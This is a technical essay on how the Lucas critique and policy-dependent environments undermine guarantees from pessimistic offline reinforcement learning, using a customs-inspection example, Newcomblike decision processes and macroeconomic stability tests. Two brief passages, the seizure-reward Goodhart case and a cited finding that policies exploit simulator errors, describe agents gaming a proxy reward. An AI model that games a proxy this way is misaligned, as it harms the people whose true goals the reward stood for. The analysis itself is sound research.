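### How much a shift can cost

The more the environment changes, the larger the error can be. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two environments. Researchers normally use it to compare an estimated environment with the true one, but it holds regardless of why the two environments differ.

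Let D be the total variation distance between P_μ and P_π, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event, whatever the state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not themselves change, then

gap between V^π(P_μ) and V^π(P_π) ≤ γD / (1 − γ)²

The proof looks one step ahead. Let Δ be the largest gap in value from any starting state. The agent follows the same policy in both environments, so its immediate reward is the same. Its next state may differ, because the two environments place up to a fraction D of the probability differently. No two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this adds at most D/(1 − γ). Even if the next state is the same, the rewards after it may differ, which adds at most Δ. Both amounts are one step away, so they count with weight γ:

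Δ ≤ γ × [ D/(1 − γ) + Δ ]

Solving for Δ gives the lemma. Combining it with the old guarantee produces one that allows for a response. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V^π(P_π) ≥ min V^π(P) − γD / (1 − γ)², with the minimum over all P in U

With γ = 0.9, the correction is 90 times D. A shift of 0.01 can therefore reduce the value by up to 0.9, out of a maximum of 10, and a shift of 0.1 can reduce it by up to 9. Once the shift exceeds about 0.11, the correction is larger than 10 and the bound is useless.

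These figures are slightly too high for a small shift and much too high for a larger one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the step-by-step proof, which lets the environment misplace a fresh fraction D of the probability at every step. With D = 0.1, all of it would be in the wrong place after ten steps. In fact at most 65 per cent can be, because at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, still agrees. The exact maximum is

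1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − D))

which comes to 0.83 for a shift of 0.01 and 4.74 for a shift of 0.1.

Lobel and Parr prove that this maximum is attainable with a two-state example. One could picture it as a subscription service that earns 1 a month from each subscriber and nothing from anyone who has left. If nobody leaves, a subscriber is worth 10. If the new policy leads 10 per cent of subscribers to leave each month, a subscriber is worth 5.26. The loss is so large because the agent faces the changed probabilities again at every step. A change in rewards does less damage. Lowering every reward by 0.01 would lower the value by at most 0.1, whereas a shift of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can lower it by eight times that.

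In other respects the lemma overstates the harm. D is the largest change anywhere, even in states that the new policy never reaches, and the change might help the agent. It may also move probability between equally good states, which does no harm. Hardt and Recht avoid this last problem in their version of the result by counting only errors in the expected value of the next state.

But all these limits depend on bounded rewards. Hardt and Recht also describe a simple control problem in which a small mistake about the environment has unlimited consequences. The system stores two numbers, the latest input and the one before it, and the controller has to keep them equal. If the model is right, the best rule is to enter the latest number again. But if the real system multiplies every input by 1.01, the latest number grows by 1 per cent at each step, to about 145 times its original size after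 500 steps, and the difference between the two numbers grows with it.

The corrected guarantee is hard to use mainly because the agent does not know D. Its record comes from P_μ alone, just as data from one regime give θ(λ) at only one point. One response is to assume a limit on the environment's sensitivity, which is how much the environment changes per unit of change in the policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such assumptions are hard to verify. They can also fail when the environment contains others who choose their own best response, because a tiny change in the policy can switch that response from one action to another.

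Mandal also considers an agent that can deploy one policy after another and learn from the results. He measures the agent's shortfall as how much more some fixed alternative policy would have earned in the same environments that the agent's policies produced. When the agent sees only sampled results from those policies, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a certain level, however many rounds it runs. That level is proportional to how widely the transition probabilities vary from one policy to another.

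### A customs inspection example

Suppose that a customs agency can open a shipment, which costs 1, or let it through. A smuggled shipment that gets through costs 20. Opening a shipment always reveals contraband, and contraband that the agency finds does no harm. For years the agency has opened half of all shipments at random, and 2 per cent of shippers have smuggled. Its average cost per shipment has been

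0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.70

The 2 per cent smuggle whatever the agency does, and 60 per cent of shippers never would. The other 38 per cent consider the odds. They gain 1 if contraband gets through and pay a fine of 3 if the agency finds it. If the agency opens a fraction p of shipments, smuggling is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

to each of them. This is positive only when p is below 0.25, so at 50 per cent inspection they stay honest.

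The agency now gives its record to a pessimistic agent. The record includes 10,000 shipments that officers let through, and later investigations found contraband in 200 of them. The approximate 95 per cent interval for the smuggling rate runs from 1.73 to 2.27 per cent. At the highest rate in that interval, letting a shipment through has an expected cost of 0.0227 × 20, or about 0.45. Opening it costs 1, so the agent stops all inspections. Opening only some shipments would still have a higher worst-case cost than opening none, because that cost rises steadily with the share opened.

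Once shippers learn that inspections have stopped, the 38 per cent start to smuggle. The smuggling rate rises to 40 per cent and the average cost to 0.40 × 20 = 8, more than 17 times the maximum the agent guaranteed and more than 11 times the agency's previous cost. The failure may take time to appear, because the average cost is 0.40, below the guaranteed maximum, until shippers notice the change.

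Because smuggling was rare, the agent stopped the inspections that had kept it rare. In P_μ, the only use of opening a crate is to find out what is in it. P_μ leaves out the deterrent effect on other shippers because that effect depends on the overall inspection rate, and the record contains only one rate.

Poor coverage did not cause this failure, since each of the two actions makes up half of the record and the coverage ratio for a policy of never inspecting is 1/0.5 = 2. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field's caution as aimed at actions outside the dataset, but both actions here are in the dataset. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) treats coverage and a shift in the environment as separate quantities, and the example supports that separation.

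The usual checks would not have caught the problem either. Yin and colleagues advise decision makers to evaluate a learned policy on past data before using it. That test would estimate the cost of never inspecting at about 0.40, well within the guarantee. Steier recommends a "deployment gate", which holds a policy back if the data do not cover it well enough. The gate would let this policy through, because half of the record covers the action it takes.

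More data would actually have made things worse. The table shows what the agent does with records of different sizes if 2 per cent of the uninspected shipments in each turn out to contain contraband. (The interval is crude for 50 shipments, but an exact one would lead to the same choice.)

| Uninspected shipments on record | Upper limit on smuggling | Agent's choice | Guaranteed maximum cost | Actual cost |
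|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9% | Open everything | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.27% | Open nothing | 0.46 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.03% | Open nothing | 0.41 | 8 |

With data from only 50 shipments, the agent is too unsure of the smuggling rate to stop inspecting, so shippers have no reason to change their behaviour. Increasing the data from 10,000 shipments to a million makes the agent's guarantee more precise but doesn't correct its error.

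For a single decision, the counterpart of the simulation lemma is the shift times the amount at stake, or 0.38 × 20 = 7.6. Adding this to 0.46 gives a corrected limit of 8.06, which is just above the actual cost of 8. But to calculate this limit, the agent would have to know the shift of 0.38, which depends on the gains, fines and scruples of people who were not smuggling while the agency collected its data.

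To include a smuggling rate of 40 per cent, the agent's interval would have to extend 38 percentage points above the estimate, nearly 140 times its actual half-width of 0.27 points. With a million shipments on record, the factor would be nearly 1,400. Designers have no statistical reason to choose an interval this wide, and *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* argues that ordinary uncertainty sets already make agents too cautious. A set that varied with the inspection rate could include the 40 per cent rate without being so wide for every policy.

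A much smaller increase in the interval's width would have protected the agency by luck. Letting a shipment through costs as much as opening it when the smuggling rate is 5 per cent. If the interval had been 11 times as wide, its upper limit would have been above 5 per cent, and the agent would have opened everything at a cost of 1. The interval would still have excluded the smuggling rate that follows when inspections stop, so the agent would have been safe only because it never stopped them.

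A better single estimate would not solve the problem either. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe that a policy trained in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's small errors. A model can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong about the one transition that the policy learns to use repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator whose largest error in estimating any policy's value is smallest, but their analysis assumes that the real world is one fixed environment.

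In the customs example, no single smuggling rate is right for every policy. A rate of 2 per cent predicts the correct cost for 50 per cent inspection but not for no inspection. A rate of 40 per cent predicts the correct cost for no inspection, but for 50 per cent inspection it predicts 4.50 when the actual cost is 0.70. The best compromise by Dann and colleagues' standard is a rate of about 24 per cent, which still gets the cost wrong by about 3.3 for some policies.

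The guarantee can hold even when shippers respond to a change in policy. Suppose that the agency had always opened 10 per cent of shipments, so that 40 per cent of shippers smuggled. The agent would calculate that letting a shipment through costs about 8, and it would open everything. The cost would then be exactly 1, as guaranteed. The agent would still miss a better policy, since opening half of the shipments would deter most smugglers and cost only 0.70.

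## Which changes in the environment the critique covers

The customs agent's guarantee failed because shippers changed their behaviour when the inspection policy changed. Guarantees also fail for reasons unrelated to any response to the policy, and in those cases too the agency would see costs above the supposed maximum. Each of these other failures has its own remedy, but none of those remedies would have prevented the customs agent's failure.

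### Four similar failures

Poor coverage means that the record lacks the situations or actions that the new policy would lead to. Suppose that officers have never opened a refrigerated container. Opening one might cost 1, as with any other shipment, or it might cost 15 because the food inside spoils. Pessimism is designed for this kind of gap, and the pessimistic agent allows for the higher cost and leaves these containers shut. The agency can estimate the actual cost by opening 100 of them. That estimate will still hold if the agency later opens them all, because the food spoils at the same rate under every inspection policy.

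A trial like that would not have shown the agency how smugglers would respond if it stopped opening shipments. If officers let another 100 randomly chosen shipments through and went on opening half of the rest, shippers would not notice, and about 2 of the 100 would contain contraband. The agency already had plenty of data on letting individual shipments through, but none on a policy of letting every shipment through.

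Hidden causes do harm when the people who made the past decisions knew something that the record leaves out. Suppose that shippers ignore the inspection rate altogether, but that a fifth of shipments look suspicious to an experienced officer. Of those, 30 per cent contain contraband, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Officers open all the suspicious ones and enough of the others to make up half of the total. The record holds only their decisions and the resulting costs. Everything it shows about letting a shipment through therefore comes from ordinary-looking ones, which cost 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 on average. The agent stops all inspections and expects to pay 0.20. The actual cost is

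(0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01) × 20 = 1.36

compared with 0.60 under the officers, although no shipper has changed anything.

Statisticians call this confounding. The agency could remove it by choosing shipments at random for a while, or by having officers record what they noticed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another option, a policy that considers which action the decision maker was inclined to take, since that inclination carries information about the hidden cause. An agent that consulted the officers would find contraband in 12.6 per cent of the crates they wanted to open, and it would not change those inspections.

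In the original example, however, the officers already chose crates at random. The 2 per cent smuggling rate was correct for both opened and unopened crates, but it still did not predict what would happen without inspections.

Experiments with one decision don't remove every hidden cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical system that has exact estimates of how each of two treatments affects its patients. An unrecorded trait influences both blood pressure and the outcome, and two models of the disease fit all the data equally well. If patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level, the treatments' average outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2 under one model, but 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. The data therefore don't show which treatment is now better. But the patients' bodies are not responding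 to the system's policy, and a trial of the treatments on people taking the blood pressure drug would answer the question.

Drift is change that would happen under any policy. Suppose a neighbouring country doubles its tobacco tax just after the agency stops inspecting, and smuggling rises from 2 to 6 per cent. This is drift because smuggling would have risen just as much if officers had kept opening half of all crates. Letting a shipment through now costs 1.20 on average, so the agency should open everything. It can deal with drift by re-estimating the smuggling rate often and giving more weight to recent months.

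A change in other people's behaviour may also be drift. In *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026), a second agent acts according to a parameter κ. When κ changes, the transition probabilities that the learner faces also change, and the learner adapts the policy it had found for the old value. The learner's own policy does not determine κ. If it did, the learner would be in the same position as the customs agency.

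Re-estimation does not help the agency there. Data from the last month before deployment would show the same 2 per cent smuggling rate as data from years earlier. After deployment, the agency would eventually measure a rate of 40 per cent and open everything, which would bring smuggling back down to 2 per cent. The new estimate would then lead it to stop inspecting again. If it spent half its time in each phase, its average cost would be 4.50, compared with 0.70 before it had the agent.

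Goodhart's law is the closest relative of the Lucas critique. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. Most people now use the law in a broader sense, that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

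- Selecting the highest scores also selects for luck, as in the optimizer's curse.
- Extreme scores may come from conditions in which the score no longer tracks the goal.
- The person using the measure may break its link with the goal by acting on it. Somebody who relies on a model of local wind speeds and builds many windmills will slow the wind.
- Other people, with aims of their own, may exploit the measure.

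Only the last of these depends on anyone responding. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique both started as specific claims that later writers stretched, so how much they overlap depends on whose versions one uses.

The customs example can separate them. Suppose that the agent knows exactly how shippers will respond to every inspection rate, but that the agency rewards it for seizures. Opening half of all crates produces 1 seizure per 100 shipments. Opening 24 per cent produces 9.6, because at that rate 40 per cent of shippers smuggle. The agent chooses 24 per cent, and the average cost rises from 0.70 to

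0.24 + 0.76 × 0.40 × 20 = 6.32

The agent's predictions were perfect, so better predictions would not have prevented this. The agency has to reward low costs instead of seizures. In the original example, the agency already rewarded low costs, and the agent failed because it predicted those costs wrongly.

### What people respond to

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that "policy evaluation" means different things in economics and reinforcement learning. Economists use it to mean working out how people will respond to a new rule, while in reinforcement learning it means calculating how much reward a rule will collect, usually in a fixed environment. That calculation can be right even when people respond, depending on what they respond to.

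An ordinary Markov decision process already allows for people who respond to the agent's latest action, such as the shipper who takes more care the week after an inspection.

Others respond to the history of actions. Suppose that each of the 38 per cent of shippers who weigh the odds counts how many recent crates officers opened, and smuggles when the share is below a quarter. The chance of smuggling then depends on the count, which cannot be inferred from the latest action alone. The agency can still represent this by adding the count to the state. The environment is then fixed again, because a given count has the same effect whatever policy produced it.

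What an agent can learn about these shippers from the old record depends on how far back they look. If they look back over four crates, officers who open half at random will leave all four shut one time in 16. A record of 10,000 crates contains about 600 such cases, and the smuggling rate in them is 40 per cent. An agent that sees this will not stop inspections. But if the shippers look back over 100 crates, the chance that officers opened fewer than 25 of them is below one in ten million, so the record almost certainly contains no such case. This is ordinary poor coverage, and pessimism handles it, because the agent assumes the worst about what happens when the count of opened crates is very low and so keeps the count up. In both cases, the designer must have thought to include the count in the state.

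The history route is also the one central banks mostly worry about. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes people who notice that a bank's surprise decisions depart systematically from their usual pattern and then revise their beliefs about what the bank will do next.

People may also respond to the policy itself, before it has produced any actions. The simplest case is an announcement. If the agency publishes a decision to stop inspections and all the shippers who weigh the odds read it, smuggling rises to 40 per cent on the first day. If only half of them read it, smuggling rises to 21 per cent and the average cost to 4.20. Lucas was most hopeful about predicting the response to a rule that a government announces and people understand. That case is the hardest for an agent with only an old record, because an announcement can change everyone's behaviour without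 changing any of the variables the agent has recorded.

Reputation works in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. In this experiment, careful driving prevents accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of careful cars, drivers will read about them, or meet other cars of the same type, and learn that they can safely cut in. Journeys become much longer, and part of the safety benefit disappears. Although the experiment was properly randomised, it measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, not the effect of a policy of always driving carefully. If the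 manufacturer pooled the records of all its cars, drivers' meetings with other cars would count as history. For a single car with only its own record, the effect of those meetings looks like a response to its policy.

A program's code can also reveal its policy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, considers environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. Bell and colleagues note that someone who has the code can estimate how often it takes each action by running it many times, without needing to understand it.

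This gives someone who can read the code a large advantage over someone who can only watch. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an observer who has seen all the system's decisions and their results still cannot tell which treatment it would choose for patients who take the second drug. Someone with the code could run it on such a patient to find out. A shipper with the code could also find a weakness that has never shown in the agency's behaviour.

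Causal games separate these routes formally. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) draw diagrams in which each player's decision rule has its own node, separate from the nodes for that player's actions. An arrow from the agency's inspection of a crate to a shipper's next consignment represents a response to an action, while an arrow from the agency's rule to the shipper's rule represents a response to a policy. The paper also distinguishes interventions made before the players choose their rules, to which the players can adapt, from those made afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases where each player sees only some of the interventions, as when only half of the shippers read an announcement.

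### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In the customs example, a designer had to decide what the state would include. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised pessimistic agent that does not depend on this choice, and it is a good test of how far pessimism can go. In general, the agent's calculations are too large for any computer.

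A world-model here takes the entire history and the next action, and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. The agent starts by dividing its belief among a countable class of world-models. After each step it updates the shares by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain belief. It then ranks the models by belief and keeps them from the top down until they hold more than a share β of the total. If β is 0.95 and three models hold 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, the agent keeps the first two and ignores the third. The models it keeps are its uncertainty set, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over them.

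A pessimist avoids trying anything new, so the agent can leave any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own best worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the agent's policy ends up at least as good as the mentor's.

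The proofs assume that the true environment is one of the world-models. The authors consider this harmless if the class is large enough, for example if it contains every environment that a computer program could approximate. On that assumption they prove their main safety result. Take any event that a program can check for from the history and the next action, within set limits on time and memory. If the event has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it is at least

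1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true environment. (The event may still happen if the mentor chooses the action.) The number c comes from an imaginary environment that matches the true one exactly until the event and then pays nothing for ever. It is the agent's initial belief in that environment divided by its belief in the true one.

The proof uses the fact that no observation can distinguish the imaginary environment from the true one until the event happens. The ratio between the agent's beliefs in them therefore stays at c until then. If β is high enough, the imaginary environment is always in the uncertainty set, so an action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

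The required β may be very high. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a 95 per cent guarantee needs β = 0.99995. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long period would lower it. If this raised the agent's belief in the true environment to 0.9, a β of 0.99955 would be enough.

In the customs example, the mentor is an officer who opens half of all crates at random, so 100 unopened crates in a row is unprecedented. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause this event, even if nobody has told it how shippers respond, which gives real protection against shippers who watch the inspections. But each event has its own c, so a β that rules out 100 unopened crates in a row might not rule out opening only one crate in ten, which would attract just as many smugglers.

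The agent will also depart somewhat from the officer's habits, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether extreme pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor, and they found a simple case where it does not. The mentor tosses a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time. An outside observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will become 99 per cent certain that they don't. A shipper who counts inspections can test the agent's choices in the same way.

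World-models that depend on history can represent such a shipper, since the count is part of the history, but they cannot represent one who reads the rule in advance. Suppose the agency publishes its rule on the first morning and then lets the first crate through. The probability that the crate contains contraband is 2 per cent if the rule is "open half" and 40 per cent if the rule is "open nothing". In both cases the history is empty and the action is the same. A world-model gives only one probability for each combination of history and action, so no world-model gives both answers, however large the class is. The result on unprecedented events does not help here either, because the officer has let a single crate through thousands of times and the smugglers are already there.

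Strictly speaking, the class may still contain the truth, since some world-model has the right smuggling rate for the rule in force. The error appears when the agent uses this model to predict what would happen under another rule, because the smuggling rate in the model stays the same.

If publishing the rule is one of the agent's actions, however, or if the agent observes the text of the rule, then the rule is part of the history and a world-model can connect it with what shippers do next. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid publishing "open nothing", because doing so would be unprecedented.

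The results on prediction have the same problem. Cohen and Hutter prove that every model in the uncertainty set eventually predicts correctly what will happen under the policy the agent follows. They do not prove this for all policies, because all the data come from the agent's own policy. The agent loses belief in a model that predicts those data badly. But if two models make the same predictions for the agent's policy and different predictions for another, the agent's relative belief in them never changes.

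The result can extend to another policy if, at every step, the agent gives each action at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other policy would give it. Random inspection of half the crates meets this condition for a policy of opening nothing, with a fraction of one half. Ten unopened crates in a row are certain if nothing is opened, and have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, under random inspection. Such runs do happen, so the agent's belief in a model that is wrong about what follows them will eventually fall. This argument assumes that ten unopened crates have the same consequences whichever policy led to them, which holds for shippers who only watch the inspections but not for those who have read the rule.

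### Newcomb-like environments

Bell and colleagues drop the assumption altogether. In their Newcomblike decision processes, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy as well as the state and action, as they also do in performative reinforcement learning. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that visibly contains money. Somebody has already predicted the choice, and has put a larger sum in the closed box only if they predicted that the person would leave the open one.

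In their version the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take only the closed box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p. Taking it alone then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. For any given policy, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the average reward from following the policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

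which is 10 for an agent that always takes one box and 5 for an agent that always takes both.

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate a value for each action and eventually choose the one with the highest value. Bell and colleagues prove that such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which is the worst policy available.

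The customs agency has no ratifiable policy if shippers who are indifferent between cheating and honesty stay honest. At any inspection rate of 25 per cent or more, letting a crate through costs 0.40 and opening it costs 1, so the agency does better not to open it. At any lower rate, letting a crate through costs 8, so the agency does better to open it. A program that learned inspection by trial and error would therefore never settle on a policy, for the same reason that repeated re-estimation kept cycling.

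Bell and colleagues saw something like this in simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The agent swung from one move to another, and each swing lasted longer than the one before. They believe it never settles, but have not proved it. In other cases the same kind of agent found the best policy if it reduced its experimentation slowly enough. They also expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on what the car does, regardless of what anyone knows about its policy.

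Game theorists would describe some of these situations as games in which one player commits to a strategy and another then responds in their own best interest. A Newcomblike decision process allows any response, so it can represent human drivers, who may misjudge the small risk of a crash or have only a rough idea of how the car behaves.

Worst-case planning is possible in such environments, but not with the usual uncertainty sets. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, observe that robust Markov decision processes, the standard models for worst-case planning, normally exclude environments that depend on the policy. They built a small agent without this restriction. Each member of its uncertainty set combines a weighted probability distribution over histories with a fixed amount of value.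 When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their value to the fixed amount, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent discards them. It therefore still counts what its policy would have earned in those histories. That can matter when somebody predicts the policy, because the prediction may concern situations that never arise. The agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes.

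### Endogenous non-stationarity

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general definition. A learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity if deploying a policy π changes the transition probabilities or the rewards through the responses of others, so that P_π differs from P. The paper contrasts this with drift, which is exogenous change such as the seasons. It calls the loss from endogenous change the "train-test-deploy gap", defined as the value of a policy according to historical data minus its value after deployment. For the customs agent, the gap is 7.60 per shipment, since the data imply a cost of 0.40 and the actual cost is 8.

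Whether a problem fits this definition can depend on how one describes the state. If shippers count inspections and the state leaves out the count, the smuggling rate in that state changes with the policy, so the problem fits. If the state includes the count, the transition probabilities are the same under every policy, so the problem does not fit. If shippers instead read the rule itself, the problem fits under either description. The Lucas critique therefore applies to an agent's model of its environment as much as to the environment itself, and a better description of the state can remove some of the trouble but not all.

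Trivedi and colleagues then call a policy self-undermining if the small adjustment that most improves its value on the old data lowers its value after deployment. They prove that this happens when other people respond in their own best interest and their responses vary smoothly with the policy and harm the agent enough to outweigh the adjustment's direct benefit.

A version of the customs example in which smuggling rises gradually as inspections fall shows how strong shippers' reactions have to be. Suppose that the agency opens half of all crates and that 2 per cent of shippers smuggle. According to the old data, opening one percentage point fewer crates saves 0.006 per shipment. Each extra percentage point of smuggling costs 0.5 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.10 per shipment. The cut therefore loses money if it raises smuggling by more than 0.06 percentage points.

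The result depends heavily on the condition that responses do harm, but not all responses do. Suppose the agency had always opened 10 per cent of crates and then raised the rate to 30 per cent. The predicted average cost, based on the old data in which 40 per cent of shippers smuggled, would be 5.90. The actual cost would be 0.58, because most of the smugglers would stop.

The property also concerns only small adjustments. In the original example, no shipper changes behaviour while the agency opens at least 25 per cent of crates. The policy of opening half is therefore not self-undermining, and the first cuts in inspections save money. An agency that tested for the property at its current inspection rate would find nothing wrong, although stopping inspections altogether would multiply its costs by more than 11.

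## How often estimated relations have broken in economies

Lucas's premises imply that coefficients change when policy changes, but not by how much. Economists have tried to measure the size of the effect, mostly by studying October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it ran monetary policy. John Taylor estimated that the Fed moved its interest rate by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in 1960–79, and by 1.53 points in 1987–97 (cited in Rudebusch 2002, *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*). Under the earlier policy, the interest rate rose by less than inflation did, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms when inflation rose. Under the later policy, it became more expensive. If the critique matters in practice, equations for inflation and output that fitted the first period should have failed in the second.

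### Stability tests on American data

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, looked for such failures in quarterly American data from 1966 to 1997. One of their models was of the kind Lucas had criticised, with no term for expectations. In it, inflation depends on its values in the past four quarters and on the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. The output gap depends on its own recent values and on the real interest rate. Another model was of the kind Lucas recommended. Its equations come from the decisions of optimising households and firms, so inflation and output depend on what people rationally expect for the next quarter.

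Estrella and Fuhrer first checked whether policy had changed. They fitted a rule for the Fed's interest rate to data up to the third quarter of 1979. Its typical error was 0.77 percentage points in that period and 1.85 points afterwards. Formal tests gave less clear evidence of a change. A test's p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed, and economists usually reject stability when it is below 0.05. One test of the Fed's rule gave a p-value of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the form of the rule, and another gave 0.20 or 0.26. Estrella and Fuhrer assumed a break in 1979 partly because they knew what the Fed had done.

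They then tested whether the inflation and output equations had changed at the same time. They found no significant change in the backward-looking model, which Lucas would have expected to fail when policy changed. Its p-value was 0.35, or 0.19 when they allowed for further breaks in 1982 and 1987. The optimising model, which economists had designed to survive a change in policy, broke down, with a p-value below one in a trillion. A version of that model with more flexible error terms did better, but its p-value was still only 0.0015.

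This result is weaker than it looks. The optimising model fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation were negatively correlated with actual inflation, even in the years used to estimate it. Its rejection was due entirely to a shift in the average levels of inflation and output. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they also rejected the backward-looking model, with a p-value of 0.019 and a break in the second quarter of 1983. They concluded that none of the models could be said to have been stable over the whole period.

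They give two reasons why a backward-looking relation might survive a policy change. The policy change may have been too small to matter, or people may really form their expectations by a fixed habit. A third possibility is that the relation changed and the test did not detect it.

### A simulated economy with a known change in policy

Tests on American data cannot separate these explanations, because nobody knows the true structure of the American economy. In a simulation, the economist writes the equations and can ensure that the critique applies, so the only open question is how large its effect is.

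Rudebusch starts with a small model in which theory gives the coefficients as an explicit function of policy, as in Lucas's θ(λ). One coefficient is the share of this period's output gap that carries over to the next. If people are guided mostly by the past but give some weight to the future, this share falls from 0.92 to 0.88 when the central bank switches from a weak to a strong response to inflation and output. If people are guided mostly by their expectations, the same change lowers the share from 0.65 to 0.37. The critique holds in both cases, but it would change forecasts much only in the second.

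His main experiment uses a larger model with coefficients estimated from American data. He simulates 120 quarters under one policy, then 120 under another. The simulated households and firms learn of the new policy at once and believe in it completely. He takes three pairs of policies from published estimates of how the Fed behaved before and after about 1980, and he tries three degrees of forward-looking behaviour. He then fits a backward-looking model to each simulated history, as an economist who didn't know the true equations might, and tests it for a break.

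The usual test for this is the Chow test. The economist fits the equation once to the whole sample and once to each half separately. Let S be the sum of squared errors from the single fit, and S₁ and S₂ the sums from the two halves. Apart from a correction for the number of observations and coefficients, the test statistic is

(S − S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

If the coefficients have not changed, fitting the halves separately barely reduces the errors, so the ratio is small. Economists set the threshold so that, when nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The test's power is how often it detects a real change.

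Across 5,000 simulated histories for each combination, the test detected the break at a median rate of about 6 per cent and a maximum of 15.8 per cent. The median rate is hardly higher than the rate of false alarms the test would have raised. Rudebusch also shows that the coefficients themselves moved little, which matters more because it doesn't depend on any test. For example, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how persistent inflation is, ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across the six policies in the model where it varied most.

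The differences in persistence that Rudebusch calls modest add up over time, as small differences do in the simulation lemma. If output stays fixed, a one-point shock to inflation adds a total of 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 points, to inflation over time in one case, and 10 points in the other. When Rudebusch combined all the equations, including a central bank that responds to inflation, the paths after a shock were similar. His conclusion therefore holds for forecasts in which the central bank remains reasonably active, but it may not hold for a policy that does not respond to inflation.

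The result also depends on how strongly spending responds to the interest rate. When Rudebusch raised this response from 0.09 to 0.2, well above his own estimate, the detection rate reached 45 per cent in one case. Two of his choices may also have made the simulated change milder than the real one in the United States. In two of the three estimates for the early period, the Fed responds less than one-for-one to inflation, which would make his simulated economy unstable, so he raised those responses to 1.1. As a result, none of his simulated central banks lets the real interest rate fall as inflation rises. He also left out any change in the average inflation rate the Fed was aiming for.

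### Super exogeneity

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, ran a similar exercise and reached the opposite conclusion. In his simulated economy the critique matters a great deal, but the standard test cannot detect it in samples of realistic length. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's model poorly reproduces the ups and downs of actual economies, that its central bank sets the money supply instead of an interest rate, and that few economists still use the equations it tests, which are for consumption and the demand for money. These objections are reasons to doubt that the critique is as important in the United States as in Lindé's model, but they give no reason to trust the test.

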